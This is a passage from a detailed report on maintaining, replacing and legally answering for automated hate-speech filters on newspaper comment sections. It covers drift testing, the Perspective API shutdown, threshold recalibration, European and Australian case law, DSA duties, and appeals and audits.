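Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from each year from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 76 on the 2017 posts to 60 on the 2022 posts. Its training data ran to October 2023, so the data probably included plenty of text from all six years.

Much of this fall seems to be due to the lower share of hateful posts in the 2022 sample, which would account for most of GPT-4o's drop in precision. One small model in the study apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but only 29% of the 2022 one. If so, GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, and the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose only from about 31% to 36%. A newspaper that tracks only F1 could replace a model whose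 performance has hardly changed.

The same study tested new words more directly by comparing 341 sentences with versions in which a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", replaced an ordinary word without changing the meaning. Six of the 20 models classified the two versions differently in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9% and Perspective in 3%. A model's scores on four standard hate speech tests were a poor predictor of how well it handled changing language, though 20 models are too few to measure that relationship precisely.

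### A monthly routine

The basis of maintenance is the blind random sample from the launch test, drawn afresh each month. How large should it be? To measure a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a newspaper needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

comments of the relevant kind. Take a site with 10,000 comments a day, where 3% are hateful and the software automatically rejects 90. Suppose it expects 90% of those rejections to be right and wants to know this to within 3 points. It needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or 385 of the month's 2,700 rejections. At ten seconds each, one person can read them in about an hour.

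Measuring recall takes much more work. If the filter flags 80% of hateful comments and the site wants a margin of error of 5 points, it needs a sample of 246 hateful comments. Finding that many at random means reading about 8,200 comments, which would take one reader 23 hours. A monthly sample of 2,000 comments, as in the launch test, gives a margin of about 10 points, and combining four months of samples reduces it to 5. This is enough, because a collapse in recall from 80% to 55% would show within a month and a slow decline would show in the combined figures.

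The newspaper should decide in advance what results will make it act. One sensible trigger is a plausible range that lies entirely below the level it had accepted. If 84% of the 385 rejections were right, the true share would plausibly be between 80% and 88%, all below 90%. The community editor can then raise the upper threshold the same day, so that the filter rejects fewer comments without a person reading them, while somebody prepares a new model.

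Other triggers don't require labels. A program can list words that appear often this month but never appeared in the training data, as *No Time Like the Present* did for early 2020. That list also contained what look like usernames, so a person has to read it, but "Maskenpflicht" (compulsory masks) would have stood out. A change in the house rules or a newly opened section should also prompt an immediate check.

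Alongside the fresh sample, the newspaper needs a fixed test set of labelled comments that never go into training. Whoever runs the filter should score this set every month. Because the comments stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the software.

| Fixed test set | Fresh sample | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores | Worse results | Readers' language or topics have changed | Label new comments and retrain |
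| Different scores | Better or worse results | Someone has changed the model | Ask the supplier; measure the thresholds again |
| Same scores | Same results, but more complaints | Rules or expectations may have changed | Review the rules, then the labels |

A language model can give slightly different answers for the same comments each time it runs, so the newspaper should first score the fixed set several times to learn how much variation is normal. Later tests on that set can show that the software has stayed the same, but not that it still suits this year's comments. The newspaper should therefore add a new, dated set each year and keep the old ones.

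Kotarcic and colleagues expect that retraining a deployed classifier will take fewer new examples than developing it did, and will be needed less often unless language shifts dramatically. A simple method, the sliding window, adds recent comments to the training data and drops the oldest. Examples of a seasonal topic may drop out of the window before the topic returns, which is a reason to keep some older examples of rare but serious abuse, such as threats.

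Along with its thresholds, the newspaper should record each version's training dates and, for a language model, the exact prompt. Hartmann and colleagues point to EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source testing program, as a good example. Its contributors give a task a new version number whenever a change affects results, and record the date and reason. Jigsaw, by contrast, announced changes to Perspective in an online group but said it couldn't cover every update there.

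The old model and its thresholds should stay ready to use for at least a month after a switch. Both are needed to switch back, because thresholds chosen for the new model won't fit the old one.

### The feedback trap

The easiest comments to retrain on are those that moderators have already checked, but moderators mostly check what the filter flags. Suppose a new insult for refugees appears in 50 comments a day and the filter scores them 0.04. The site publishes them all without a moderator seeing them, so the next model gets no examples of the insult labelled as hate speech and misses it again. The problem gets worse if the publisher treats every published comment as an acceptable example, because each month then adds 1,500 examples that train the model to score the insult as harmless.

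Tests on flagged comments won't reveal the problem, because precision can stay at 90% while the filter misses more and more.

The Swiss pipeline could have this problem because its app showed moderators and volunteers the highest-scoring comments first. *No Time Like the Present* suggests saving work by labelling the comments the model is least certain about. This helps with borderline cases but not with the insult, because a score of 0.04 is far from borderline.

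The same thing happens with automatic rejections. If a filter wrongly rejects a comment over a dialect phrase and nobody reviews the rejections, no corrected label reaches the training data.

The monthly random sample can reveal the new insult. About ten of its 2,000 comments would contain the word, enough for an attentive reader to notice. The newspaper could then search its archive for the word and label a few hundred examples. Reports from readers also help, because they reach moderators whatever the comment's score. The newspaper can test the filter on each month's sample and later use that sample for training, as long as it keeps the fixed test set separate.

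### When the service closes

A publisher can maintain its filter well and still lose access to it. Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, though it says various tools inspired by Perspective exist. Perspective's customers have included The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Publishers have disclosed little about what they will use instead, so the best evidence comes from companies that supply comment and forum software.

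Discourse, which makes software for online forums, has the clearest replacement plan. Its Perspective plugin could warn people before they posted and flag posts for moderators. In January, Falco (2026), in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, advised users to switch to Discourse's own AI and automation tools. In the latest version of the same discussion, Discourse staff write that they have been contacting affected customers, and they direct everyone to a feature called Workflows, which can use inexpensive AI models included with every hosting plan. The replacement also needs maintenance. When one forum owner complained that the language model he had tried wasn't good enough, he was told it was several versions out of date.

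Coral's position is less clear. According to Coral's *Toxic Comments*, an older help page, the software warned writers whose comments scored above 0.8 on Perspective and let them revise. Revised comments that still scored above 0.8 went to a moderator. Each newsroom applied to Jigsaw for its own access key, so each has to find out what its installation will do when Perspective stops responding. If the software publishes comments that have no score, the filter will stop working without any visible error. If it holds them, moderators will face a full queue on New Year's Day. A newsroom can test this by switching off the connection for an hour on a quiet morning.

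No clear public record shows what Coral will offer instead. Its owner, Vox Media, has also been split up. Aftermath's *With Vox Sale, Digital Media Networks Take Another Step Closer* reports that James Murdoch is buying Vox, its podcasts and New York Magazine for more than $300 million, while sites such as The Verge go elsewhere. Newsrooms that rely on Coral should ask who will maintain it. Because the code is open, a newsroom with a developer could connect a different scoring service itself.

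OpenWeb has built its own replacement, a language model for moderation called Aida. OpenWeb's *An Update to our Community Policy* announced that the model was free to all partners while still in open testing. OpenWeb later compared Aida with OpenAI's free moderation service and reported 11.2% higher precision and 32% higher recall. However, a panel of other language models decided which answers were correct, with no human check. Language models can share the same mistakes, as the bias against the word "you" shows, so a publisher should test Aida on comments that its own moderators have labelled. OpenWeb says Aida works alongside more than 25 other models but has not made clear whether Perspective is still one of them.

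Moving to another free service postpones the problem. OpenAI shut down its older moderation models in October 2025 and told users to switch to a newer one. The code change was easy, but a site that kept its old thresholds could not be sure they still worked.

### Replacing one model with another

The new model should first score every comment alongside the old one for a few weeks, with only the old model's scores affecting what happens to comments. Logora's *Why generic toxicity models fail on opinion pieces* describes a free program, OpenModeration, that connects to more than ten moderation services at once, making it easier to compare candidates. Logora sells a competing model, so the newspaper should do the comparison itself.

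People then label a sample from these weeks without seeing either score. Part of the sample needs to be random so that the newspaper can measure both models fairly. It also needs extra comments on which the models disagree, to understand how they differ. The newspaper should not treat the old filter's outputs as the correct answers. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers trained classifiers on labels from Perspective and then used Perspective to evaluate them, so a model could score well by reproducing Perspective's mistakes.

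The old thresholds have to go, because equal scores from two models don't mean the same thing. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores to a collection that was half toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.9 really meant a 90% chance in that collection, or odds of 9 to 1. In a comment section where 3% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same text are

9 × (0.03 / 0.97) ≈ 0.28,

which is a probability of about 22%. A model calibrated to that comment section would score the comment 0.22, although both models read the evidence in the same way. Even two models from the same maker can need different settings. Discourse suggested a threshold of 0.9 for Perspective's standard toxicity model and said that 0.7 was reasonable for the one that detects severe toxicity.

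The newspaper should instead find the scores at which the new model gives the precision it wants. Take the imaginary site that publishes comments when no more than about 5% of those near the threshold break the rule, and rejects them when at least 90% do. Its labelled sample might look like this:

| Comments scoring about | Old model: share that breaks the rule | New model: share that breaks the rule |
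|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.12 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 55% | 91% |
| 0.97 | 91% | 98% |

The thresholds were 0.12 and 0.97 with the old model and should be 0.05 and 0.90 with the new one. If the newspaper kept the old thresholds, it would publish comments of which up to 14% break the rule, and its moderators would read many comments that the software could have safely rejected.

When two models have the same precision, the better one flags more of the rule-breaking comments or leaves fewer comments for people to review. A site's approval rate is a poor guide to which model is better. Logora reports that approvals at the Mexican newspaper Milenio rose from about 60% to between 80% and 85% after the paper adopted Logora's model, but a filter that let more abuse through would also raise the rate.

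Long comments are worth checking separately when a publisher replaces Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation didn't mention this limit. A replacement that reads the whole comment may find insults near the end that Perspective never scored, and moderators could mistake the additional flags for oversensitivity.

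Perspective will be unavailable after 31 December, so anyone still using it should run their fixed test set through it before then and save the scores with the date and thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, which allow a general comparison but don't show how it handled a particular newspaper's comments. A newsroom without a tested replacement by the deadline should open fewer articles to comments and have moderators approve the comments, rather than apply the old thresholds to a new service.

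### The Swiss handover problem

A classifier built with a university can run into the same difficulty even if no company shuts it down. When Kotarcic and colleagues described Bot Dog, it ran on university servers and the researchers still checked its performance after each retraining. They warned that the NGO and the media companies might not have the infrastructure to run and maintain it on their own.

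Their own set-up was large for a newsroom. One training run took about eight hours on 16 graphics processors, and they had to keep requesting more as the collection of labelled comments grew. The hardware was old even then, and a single ordinary server can now run a model of this size on a newspaper's daily comments. The hardware is easier to replace than the researcher who notices that a retrained model is worse than the last one and stops it from going live. The pipeline could retrain automatically, so without that person a bad batch of labels could change what readers are allowed to say.

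The partners should rehearse the handover while the researchers are still there. The publisher's staff, or whoever will take over, should retrain the model, test it, put it into use and restore the old version without help. If they can't, the partners still have time to simplify the system or pay someone to run it. The agreement also has to let the publisher keep the code, the model and its own labelled comments.

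### Who pays for upkeep

| Arrangement | Who pays to run and update the model | What the publisher still has to do | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Google | Check results and set thresholds | Google's decision to close it |
| Commercial supplier | The publisher, through its fee | Check results and report errors | A closure, takeover or price rise |
| Own or open-weight model | The publisher | Everything | The departure of the engineer who understands it |
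| Rented language model | The publisher, by amount of text | Check results and revise the prompt | The developer retiring the model |
| University or NGO partnership | Grants and university budgets | Check results and often supply labels | The end of the grant |

The publisher has to check the filter's results under every arrangement, even if the software is free. Small and large sites both need a monthly sample of about 2,000 comments, because the margin of error depends mainly on the size of the sample. That is less than 1% of the month's comments for a newspaper that gets 10,000 a day, but 13% for a local paper that gets 500. A paper that small might do better to have people read all its comments.

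Small publishers that use the same filter could split the work of labelling a common test set, which all of them could use to detect when the supplier had changed the model. Each would still need a small sample of its own comments.

Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to share the cost of a successor to Perspective, so that losing one funder would slow the work but not end it. Their plan is mainly for researchers, who need a common measuring tool, but it could also serve newspapers. They admit that it has no lasting source of funding yet, because grants end while the tool still needs maintenance, and they don't estimate the cost. They have also asked Jigsaw to hand Perspective to a group that could maintain it, or at least to release the models and the instructions it gave its raters. A similar transfer took place in 2022, when Meta's testing platform Dynabench passed to MLCommons,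 a non-profit whose working group on AI risk includes companies, universities and civil-society groups.

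## Answering for comments published and comments removed

Every filter will sometimes let through a comment that harms someone and sometimes reject one that harms nobody. The first error is much more serious for the publisher, because a person defamed in a comment can sue and may win damages, while a reader whose harmless comment is rejected can usually get an explanation at most.

### Delfi and the limits of a word filter

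In January 2006 the Estonian news portal Delfi reported that a ferry company had destroyed a planned public road across the frozen sea. The article drew 185 comments in two days, and about 20 of them threatened or insulted the company's main owner. Six weeks later his lawyers asked Delfi to delete those comments and pay him about €32,000. Delfi deleted them the same day but refused to pay, according to *Case of Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015). The Estonian courts awarded the owner €320. Delfi complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the award violated its freedom of expression, and lost in 2015 by fifteen votes to two, as WAN-IFRA reported.

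Delfi published about 10,000 comments a day automatically, but its software deleted those containing certain stems of obscene words, and any reader could have a comment removed by marking it as insulting or hateful. The judges accepted that Delfi had not wholly neglected its duty, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but they faulted the word filter for missing hate speech and incitement to violence. The filter could miss comments like the one urging readers to put L. "into the oven" or the one telling him to drown himself, because neither message needs an obscene word.

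The judges also rejected the idea that Delfi was a passive host. Delfi invited comments, which brought in visitors and so advertising income. It set the rules, and once a comment was online, only Delfi could delete it, not the person who wrote it.

The Estonian Supreme Court wrote that Delfi should have prevented the comments from being published, and also that it should have removed them on its own initiative afterwards. Inforrm (2015) explains that the European judges based liability on the slow removal, so a publisher can comply without pre-moderation. Wolters Kluwer's *MTE v Hungary* quotes a passage on hate speech and direct threats that allows states, but does not oblige them, to hold news portals liable if they fail to remove clearly unlawful comments without delay, even when nobody has complained.

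By October 2009, a few months after its defeat in the Estonian Supreme Court, Delfi had a team of moderators. It also made people who had posted offensive comments read and accept the rules before they could post again. In August 2009 it received 190,000 comments and removed 15,000, mostly spam or irrelevant remarks. Fewer than 0.5% of all comments were defamatory, or fewer than 950 that month.

Suppose there were 950 such comments a month, and a filter caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the other comments. It would produce about 10,200 flags a month, and about one in 13 would be correct. Deleting every flagged comment would badly disrupt the discussion, but a moderator could read each day's flags in under an hour. The *Delfi* ruling therefore gives publishers good reason to send more comments to moderators, including at weekends, rather than let software delete them.

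### Vulgar comments and a politician's Facebook wall

Eight months later the European Court of Human Rights decided a Hungarian case the other way, in *Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete and Index.hu Zrt v. Hungary* (2016). The applicants were the news portal Index.hu and MTE, a self-regulatory body of internet content providers. Readers of both had posted vulgar comments about a real estate website. Neither applicant checked comments before publication, but both carried disclaimers and let readers request deletions. The Hungarian courts had held them liable regardless of what they knew, and ordered them to pay legal costs but no damages.

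The European judges found that this violated the applicants' freedom of expression. Voorhoof and Lievens (2016) explain that the Hungarian courts had not weighed free expression against the company's commercial reputation, and that the applicants had removed the comments promptly once they knew of them. In a separate opinion published by the European Court of Human Rights, Judge Kūris called the comments "value judgments of no value whatsoever", but he thought the portals could not have recognised them in advance as clearly unlawful because they were neither hate speech nor incitement.

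The applicants had argued that automatic liability would leave publishers safe only if they checked every comment before publication or closed the comment section. Together, the two rulings give European publishers a better option. They can actively look for threats and hate speech, and deal with ordinary insults when somebody complains. To do this, they need a filter that scores insults separately.

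*Sanchez v. France* (2023) extended this responsibility beyond publishers. Julien Sanchez, a French politician, had left other people's hateful comments about Muslims on his public Facebook wall during an election campaign. The French courts fined him, and the European judges found no violation of his freedom of expression. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, groups the case with *Delfi* but notes that it concerned criminal liability. The judges also wrote that some moderation after publication, or automatic filtering, was desirable to find clearly unlawful comments quickly. They gave weight to Sanchez's role as a politician, so the ruling doesn't transfer directly to newspapers, but it suggests that publishers that moderate their own websites carefully could still be at risk if they neglect their Facebook pages.

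### The United States and Australia

In the United States, L. could have sued the people who wrote the comments but almost certainly not Delfi. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A second clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York court ruling that treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all.

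Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added one for some sex-trafficking claims. It also doesn't protect a newspaper's own articles. For ordinary comments, though, it gives publishers no incentive to filter either strictly or loosely. The New York Times employed 14 moderators despite having this protection, so legal risk is not the only reason to moderate.

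Australia went much further than *Delfi*. Dylan Voller, whose treatment in youth detention had been national news, sued three media companies over comments on their Facebook pages without first asking them to delete anything. In 2021 the High Court ruled five to two that the companies were publishers of the comments, including those they had never read, because they had set up the pages and encouraged people to respond. The ruling didn't decide whether the comments were defamatory or whether the companies had a defence. One approach discussed at the earlier trial was that a company could put very common words on Facebook's list of forbidden words, which would hide nearly every comment, and then approve comments one by one. CNN instead closed its Facebook pages to Australian users.

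New South Wales and other parts of Australia began softening the rule in July 2024. An organisation that runs a page or comment section there now has a defence if it offers an accessible way to complain and takes reasonable steps to block the material within seven days of a written complaint, so publishers gain more from answering complaints promptly than from reading every comment in advance. Seven days is still far too long for the person under attack, because most of the discussion takes place on the first day.

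### What *Russmedia* may change

On 2 December 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled in a case about an online advertisement, and the ruling may also matter for comments. An unknown person had posted a false advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian website, saying that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The first court to hear the case awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court ruled that Russmedia was only a host and owed her nothing.

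The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed with the appeal court's approach. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), Russmedia was a controller of the woman's data under the GDPR, the European data protection law. It had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. If neither was true, it had to refuse the advertisement unless another exception applied. The usual protection for hosts could not release it from these duties.

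Sensitive data includes political opinions, religion, ethnicity and health, all of which are common in comment sections. heise online's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* explains that if a comment merely insults someone, the site can wait for a report before deleting it. If the comment also gives the person's name and political views, the ruling would require the site to find it before publication, identify its author and block it if the person named hasn't consented.

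It is uncertain whether the Russmedia ruling applies to newspapers. Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, finds little in the court's reasoning that would confine it to marketplaces. The court relied on the site's commercial purposes, its sorting of advertisements into categories and the broad rights it claimed over users' material. Many newspapers also earn money from comments, sort them and claim the right to reuse them.

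Korpisaari points out that nobody in the case invoked the GDPR's special rules for journalism, so the judgment leaves open how it applies in editorial settings. Newspapers may find those rules hard to rely on. Korpisaari notes that Russmedia could hardly have claimed to be doing journalism while insisting that it was a neutral host, and a newspaper defending its comment section could face the same contradiction.

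Hamburg's data protection authority, Der Hamburgische Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, takes a middle position in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026), which covers social media but doesn't discuss news sites. It argues that platforms may have to check commercial accounts in advance but generally not private users, because delays and wrongful blocking would restrict free expression. After a complaint, however, a platform must remove the unlawful post and take reasonable steps against recognisably identical ones. Readers who comment on articles are much more like private users than like advertisers, so this is a sensible working rule for newspapers until a court decides.

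A newspaper could begin by sending a moderator any comment that appears to name a private person together with an illness, a religion or an address. Politicians need less protection, since the GDPR has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The newspaper shouldn't leave these decisions to its readers. Barnoy compared users, software and moderators at AOL and found that users wanted to keep the two comments revealing private details 84% of the time, more than in any other category. The professional moderators had blocked one of the two.

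The bigger risk is that publishers overreact. Keller expects platforms to remove lawful posts and settle claims to avoid becoming the next test case. Checking comments in advance can also expose a host to other claims, such as defamation, because it may lose its legal protection once it has seen an unlawful comment. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to prevent this, but Keller notes that it protects only "diligent" checks, so lawyers can still argue that a particular check wasn't diligent.

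| Rule | When a publisher risks liability for a reader's comment | Likely effect on filtering |
|---|---|---|
| *Delfi* (2015) | It leaves up clearly unlawful hate speech or threats, even without a complaint | Stricter for hate and threats |
| *MTE and Index.hu* (2016) | Not for merely vulgar comments that it removes promptly once it knows of them | Looser for insults |
| *Sanchez* (2023) | It leaves clearly unlawful comments on a page it controls | Stricter on social media pages |
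| Section 230 | Almost never | Left to house rules |
| *Voller* (2021) | A comment on its page is defamatory and no defence applies | Much stricter, or no comments |
| Australian reforms (from 2024) | It fails to act within seven days of a complaint | Looser, with more work on complaints |
| *Russmedia* (2025), if it covers comments | It publishes sensitive data about someone without checking | Much stricter before publication |

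### What publishers owe the people they reject

Removing a comment restricts somebody's speech even when the removal is right. The Estonian Supreme Court said so in *Delfi*, before concluding that the portal's duty to protect L.'s reputation justified the restriction. But a newspaper is a private organisation and may reject lawful comments under its house rules, so commenters seldom have a right to be published, though they may have a right to know what happened to their comments.

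In the European Union, that right comes mainly from the DSA, and it depends on how the law classifies the comment section. A *hosting service* stores information for its users. An *online platform* is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public, and it has more duties. The DSA exempts hosting services from the online platform category if their public feature is minor and purely ancillary to another service. Its introduction gives newspaper comments as an example that could qualify, if they are clearly ancillary to news published under the publisher's editorial responsibility. An ordinary comment section is therefore probably a hosting service but not an online platform. A newspaper whose readers can start their own discussions and follow one another would find it harder to argue that these features are minor and purely ancillary.

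| Duty under the DSA | Ordinary comment section | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the moderation rules and tools, including algorithms and human review (Article 14) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a yearly moderation report, with the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools (Article 15) | Yes | Exempt |
| Accept reports of illegal content and tell the person who reported it what was decided (Article 16) | Yes | Yes |
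| Give the writer reasons for a removal (Article 17) | Yes | Yes |
| Offer an internal appeal that software alone doesn't decide (Article 20) | Only if it is an online platform | Exempt |
| Take part in outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | Only if it is an online platform | Exempt |

A small firm, with fewer than 50 employees and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, still has to give reasons under the DSA when it removes a comment. The duty applies whether the comment was removed for breaking the law or the publisher's own rules, as long as the publisher has an electronic address for the writer. The notice must state the facts behind the decision, the rule or law applied, whether software was involved and how the writer can object. Article 17 refers to restrictions on the "visibility" of a user's content. A publisher would be wise to assume that this includes a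 comment it rejects before anyone sees it.

The *Russmedia* ruling complicates the duty to tell writers when their comments are removed. *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) gives the example of a false post about the politician Marine Le Pen. If Le Pen complains of defamation, the platform must tell the writer about the removal. But if she complains about the same post under data protection law, she can argue that the platform must not tell the writer, and authorities and courts have generally taken that view for search engines. A newspaper that has to remove a comment over someone's private data should get legal advice before sending its usual notice, and the notice should not repeat the data.

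The DSA doesn't help the reader in Basel who wrote "Danke, Rudi!", because it covers only services offered to people in the EU, and Switzerland is not a member. Britain has no equivalent either. The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services where users can encounter one another's posts, but it exempts those where users can only comment on or review the provider's own content and react to or share those comments. The exemption covers a normal comment section under news articles but not a separate forum. British publishers are still subject to the ordinary law on contempt and defamation. The Defamation Act 2013 gives website operators a defence and specifies that moderating comments doesn't by itself defeat it, so publishers don't have to avoid reading comments to keep that defence.

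The people who report comments also need an answer. *Governance of Digital Hate Speech from the Users' Perspective* (Lobinger, Lucchesi and Venema, 2024), the English report of the Swiss study of users, examined 16 Swiss news sites and five social media platforms and drew on seven focus groups with 34 people. The news sites generally confirmed receiving a report but did not tell users the outcome. Among the platforms, only YouTube had a page where people could follow their reports. Many participants had stopped reporting because they doubted that a single report made any difference. They also assumed that Swiss news sites received few enough comments for people to moderate carefully, so a site that gets 10,000 comments a day should tell its readers how many it receives.

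### How readers judge removals

Experiments give little support for the idea that readers resent software removing comments more than they resent a person doing it.

In *When AI Moderates Online Content* (2022), Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar showed 676 people posts that a system had or hadn't flagged as hate speech or as signs of suicidal thoughts, and told them that artificial intelligence, a person or both had made the decision. On average, participants trusted the software as much as the human. Those who considered machines accurate and objective trusted it more, while those who thought machines couldn't understand nuance trusted it less. Letting participants suggest improvements to the system increased their trust because it gave them a sense of control.

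In *Common Sense or Censorship* (2021), João Gonçalves and colleagues ran a larger test with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. They varied whether a person or an algorithm had deleted a post, whether the post contained swearing or hate speech, and how much explanation the notice gave. Participants considered the algorithm more transparent than the person, especially when neither gave any explanation. A link to the community guidelines made participants see the decision as less fair and trust the moderator less. This is awkward for publishers, because a link to the rules is a very common explanation and the easiest to provide.

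In *Effect of Transparency and Trust on Acceptance of Automatic Online Comment Moderation Systems* (2019), Jens Brunk, Jana Mattern and Dennis Riehle report an online experiment which found that people have to see such a system as transparent before they trust it. But making the system objectively more transparent by adding explanations didn't make people more willing to accept it.

All three experiments measured people's opinions of a removal, not whether it was right. People who consider an unexplained algorithm transparent are mistaken, and a publisher could exploit that mistake by mentioning the software and explaining nothing. People judging a stranger's deleted post in a survey may also react differently when the post is their own. The findings are a good reason to tell people that software was involved, because disclosure seems to reduce trust only slightly, but they give little reason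 to expect that explanations will satisfy readers whose comments are rejected. The better argument for explanations is that readers need them to spot mistakes and object.

### A notice and an appeal

Suppose the software rejects the tram comment from the beginning of this account. A useful notice could read:

> Your comment "Send the whole lot back where they came from" under "City buys faulty trams" has not appeared. Our software rejected it under rule 3, which forbids attacks on people because of their origin. No moderator has read it. If you think this is a mistake, you can press "Ask a person to check" and add a sentence if you like.

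The writer can see at once that the software mistook trams for people. The notice leaves out the score, which would mean nothing to the writer and would help abusers test new spellings. It names one specific rule, in line with the finding that linking only to the guidelines does more harm than good.

Identifying which rule a comment breaks is hard. When Barnoy's participants wanted to remove a comment and chose one of the five categories as the reason, their choice matched the researchers' category only 61% of the time. A moderator should therefore be able to uphold a rejection on appeal under a different rule, as long as the commenter is told of the change and can respond.

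Someone who did not make the original decision should decide the appeal, and should read the article and the thread before seeing the software's result or a colleague's decision. A quick answer matters as much as a careful one, so a newspaper could promise to respond within two hours during the day and by mid-morning for appeals made overnight. If it restores a comment, it should place it among the newest ones, where people will see it, and correct the comment's label in its training data.

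Handling appeals takes little time. The imaginary site's software rejects 90 comments a day. If its moderators reject another 200 and one writer in ten appeals, the newspaper gets 29 appeals a day, which take about an hour at two minutes each. One appeal per comment is enough, and the newspaper can limit people who appeal against everything. People who report a comment should also be able to appeal if the newspaper leaves it up. Otherwise, the appeal system would help only people who want more published.

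Successful appeals are a poor measure of how often the filter is wrong. The site's software automatically rejects about 2,700 comments a month. If 9% of those rejections are wrong, and one in ten of the affected writers appeals and wins, the newspaper will restore 24 of the 243 wrongly rejected comments. It could then truthfully state in its yearly report that it reversed only 0.9% of automatic rejections, which is a tenth of the actual error rate. The newspaper should publish the error rate from its blind random checks and give the appeal figures separately.

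### One rejected joke and four organisations

A publisher that builds its filter with partners can find it hard to say who is responsible for a mistake. Lobinger and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", a term from earlier research. Each participant contributes to the outcome, so each can blame another.

A hypothetical Austrian newspaper uses a filter built the same way as Bot Dog. An NGO helped write the definition of hate speech, which includes attacks on political groups. A university collected the labels and trained the model. A software company runs it, and the newspaper has set it to reject every comment that scores above 0.95. A reader posts the old joke about the Greens and watermelons. The model scores it 0.96 and the software rejects it, although the newspaper's house rules allow jokes about parties.

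The company's log can show the removed joke's score, the model version and the threshold, but not why the model gave that score. The university can search its training data and find that student assistants labelled similar jokes as hate speech. The NGO can explain that it wanted to protect people from attacks on their political views. Only the newspaper knows that its rules permit the joke. Each did what it had agreed to do, and the mistake arose because nobody compared the university's definition of hate speech with the newspaper's rules.

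| | Can explain | Can correct | Can compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Its rules and threshold | Publish the joke, raise the threshold, send political comments to a moderator | Apologise to the reader; pay if a court orders it |
| Software company | The score, version and time | Change the settings, restore an earlier version | Repay the newspaper if the contract provides for it |
| University | The training labels and known weaknesses | Relabel the jokes and retrain | Usually only by repairing the model |
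| NGO | The purpose of the definition | Propose a narrower definition | Usually nothing |

The reader shouldn't have to know any of this. Their account is with the newspaper, which chose the filter and decided to let it reject comments without a human check. The newspaper should therefore answer the appeal, publish the joke the same day and get the explanation from its partners afterwards. If it were enough to say "our supplier's system made an error", the newspaper could avoid responsibility for any decision by outsourcing it.

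Users whose comments are wrongly rejected are unlikely to receive compensation. The DSA lets them seek it for loss that a service causes by breaching its duties, but a wrongful rejection isn't automatically a breach, and the loss from an unpublished comment is hard to prove. If the filter misses a threat and a court orders the newspaper to pay the victim, the newspaper can try to recover the money from the software company, provided that their contract covers such failures. It has much less chance of recovering anything from a university or an NGO that supplied a free research model without guarantees, so in practice the newspaper bears most of the financial risk of using one.

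The university and the NGO still have obligations. The university should tell every newspaper that uses the model about the watermelon jokes, because their filters probably all reject these jokes too. The NGO should publish its definition along with the cases on which people disagreed. The partners can each name one person in advance who must answer questions about a mistake within, say, five working days. A newspaper that gets no answer in that time should stop the filter from rejecting that type of comment automatically.

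### Confidentiality and outside audit

Readers and researchers can't check such a system if everything about it is secret. The Swiss non-disclosure agreements kept the comments and the code private, but Kotarcic and colleagues still published their methods and test results. They say their system helps to meet two needs identified by earlier research: showing moderators its overall error rates and explaining individual labels. Both are useful to moderators, but a reader whose comment was removed gets neither.

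Publishers have good reasons to keep the comments private. Deleted comments include threats, libel and other people's private details, and publishing them would repeat the harm that deletion was meant to prevent. Removing names isn't always enough, because the text may still identify someone. News sites also have a commercial interest in hiding how much abuse they receive. This is a much weaker reason, but an agreement that covers "all data" protects it just as well. Der Standard's open archive shows that a newspaper can share even deleted comments with researchers.

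The Swiss agreements also leave the three news sites unnamed. This is harder to defend than withholding the comments, because people can't object to a filter if they don't know it screens their comments. In the EU, a publisher has to describe its moderation tools in its terms, and no agreement with a partner should prevent that.

Keeping a model's code secret matters less than it seems, because the code would show how the researchers trained the model but little about how often it wrongly rejects comments in dialect. To measure this, an auditor needs to run comments through the model, as outsiders did with Perspective. Open access also lets abusers practise getting past the filter, so a publisher may prefer to give access only to registered researchers and limit how many texts they can send.

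An auditor with this access can test the model, but needs internal records to check the newspaper's moderation decisions. Under a confidentiality agreement, the newspaper could let the auditor draw a random sample of published and rejected comments and have people label them on the newspaper's computers. The auditor would take away only the totals, and would publish how many rejections were wrong, how many rule-breaking comments the filter missed, and how the results differed between languages and groups.

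The agreement must let the auditor publish these totals without the newspaper's approval. The newspaper could have two weeks to point out factual errors or private data, but it could not remove a number for being embarrassing. Otherwise the public would see only the audits that went well, and a newspaper with a bad filter would look the same as one that had never ordered an audit.

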